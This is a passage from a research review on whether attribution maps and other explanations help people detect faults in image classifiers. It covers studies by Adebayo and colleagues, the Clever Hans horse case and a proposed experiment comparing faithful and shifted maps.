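An engineer may want to judge a whole model instead of one prediction. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predicted labels and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, and 1 or 2 for one whose training data contained wrong labels. Participants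 rejected the second model mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong, not because of the maps.

For a model that relied on the background, the median was 2 with the gradient or SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected places, yet some still recommended the model. The maps may have helped here, but we can't tell how much without a comparison group that saw no maps.

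Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included such a group in a study of 200 people. They warned half the participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures a network's dependence on user-defined concepts, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The table gives the median recommendations.

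| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the user doesn't know what to look for. That is right if the aim is to make people reject a faulty model. But SmoothGrad did lower the median rating from 4 to 3, so it seems to have made people doubt the model without convincing them to reject it.

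In the same paper, Adebayo and colleagues tested maps on medical images, though without asking doctors to use them. One network learned to recognise hand X-rays of children before puberty by a hospital tag that the researchers had added. They compared maps of tagged X-rays from this network, and from one that correctly ignores the tag, with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match.

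| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not it mattered to the network, so a hospital that trusted them could reject a sound network. Many medical studies measure how much of a map falls on the right part of a scan, but this can't reveal the problem unless researchers also test a network that ignores that part.

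Even a perfectly faithful map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray, so an engineer who looks only at untagged X-rays will probably miss the fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown signals. But even if explanations of sound and faulty networks differ measurably, a user who has only one network and doesn't know what a normal map looks like may not notice the difference.

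### Faults that attributions did reveal

In the best-known success, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that an older kind of image classifier, not a deep network, recognised horses largely by a copyright tag (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*). The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, and the classifier gave it more weight than the horses themselves.

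They computed maps for many images, shrank them, and used a program to group similar ones. An engineer might have dismissed the pattern in one map, but it was conspicuous in a group. The fault was also easy to interpret. Because the tag was visible and confined to a small area, knowing which part of the image the classifier relied on was enough to identify the tag as the cause, and anyone can see that a copyright notice is not part of a horse.

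*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested whether explanations helped people find a fault caused by missing values in a table. Participants saw scatter plots that combined the explanations of 1,000 data points. Those given SHAP scores, or explanations from a model that adds up the effects of single features, did better than those given LIME explanations or only the model's predictions. LIME users had the same kind of display, so showing many explanations together was not enough by itself.

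The horse example has no comparison group. Someone who browsed the photographs or studied the classifier's mistakes might have found the tag without any maps. A single success also does not show how often people search maps and find nothing.

### Telling the two readings apart

One possible reason explanations fail is that they are unfaithful. Baer and colleagues' experiment supports this directly, since shifting the highlight removed most of the benefit, and the false alarms on hand X-rays do too. If this is the main problem, better attribution methods should solve it. Another possible reason is that maps leave out what people need to know. The strongest evidence for this is the BagNet maps and the many participants who failed with perfectly correct highlights, because greater faithfulness could not have helped in either case. Both problems are real, but it is still unclear which matters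 more on realistic tasks with trained networks.

An experiment could test whether attribution maps are limited mainly by unfaithfulness or by not showing what the network responds to in the highlighted area. Researchers would train a network to rely on a planted feature, then give some participants correct maps and others shifted ones. Half of each group would also learn what the network responds to in that area, for example from a short description or a set of typical patches. If unfaithfulness is the main problem, correct maps should help much more than shifted ones, with or without the added information. If missing information is the main problem, correct maps alone should help little, and the added information should help even people who have correct maps.

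*ConEx* (2026) moves towards such a test by building explanations from concepts. In one of its studies, participants see an image with a highlighted concept and choose which of five sets of examples matches it. This measures whether people recognise the concept. A full test would also require them to predict the network's output or find a fault in it.

The experiment should include people who spend the same time studying ordinary examples that the network gets right and wrong, without attribution maps, since an engineer could do that instead. It should also include networks without defects, because otherwise an explanation that made people suspicious of every network would look like a success.
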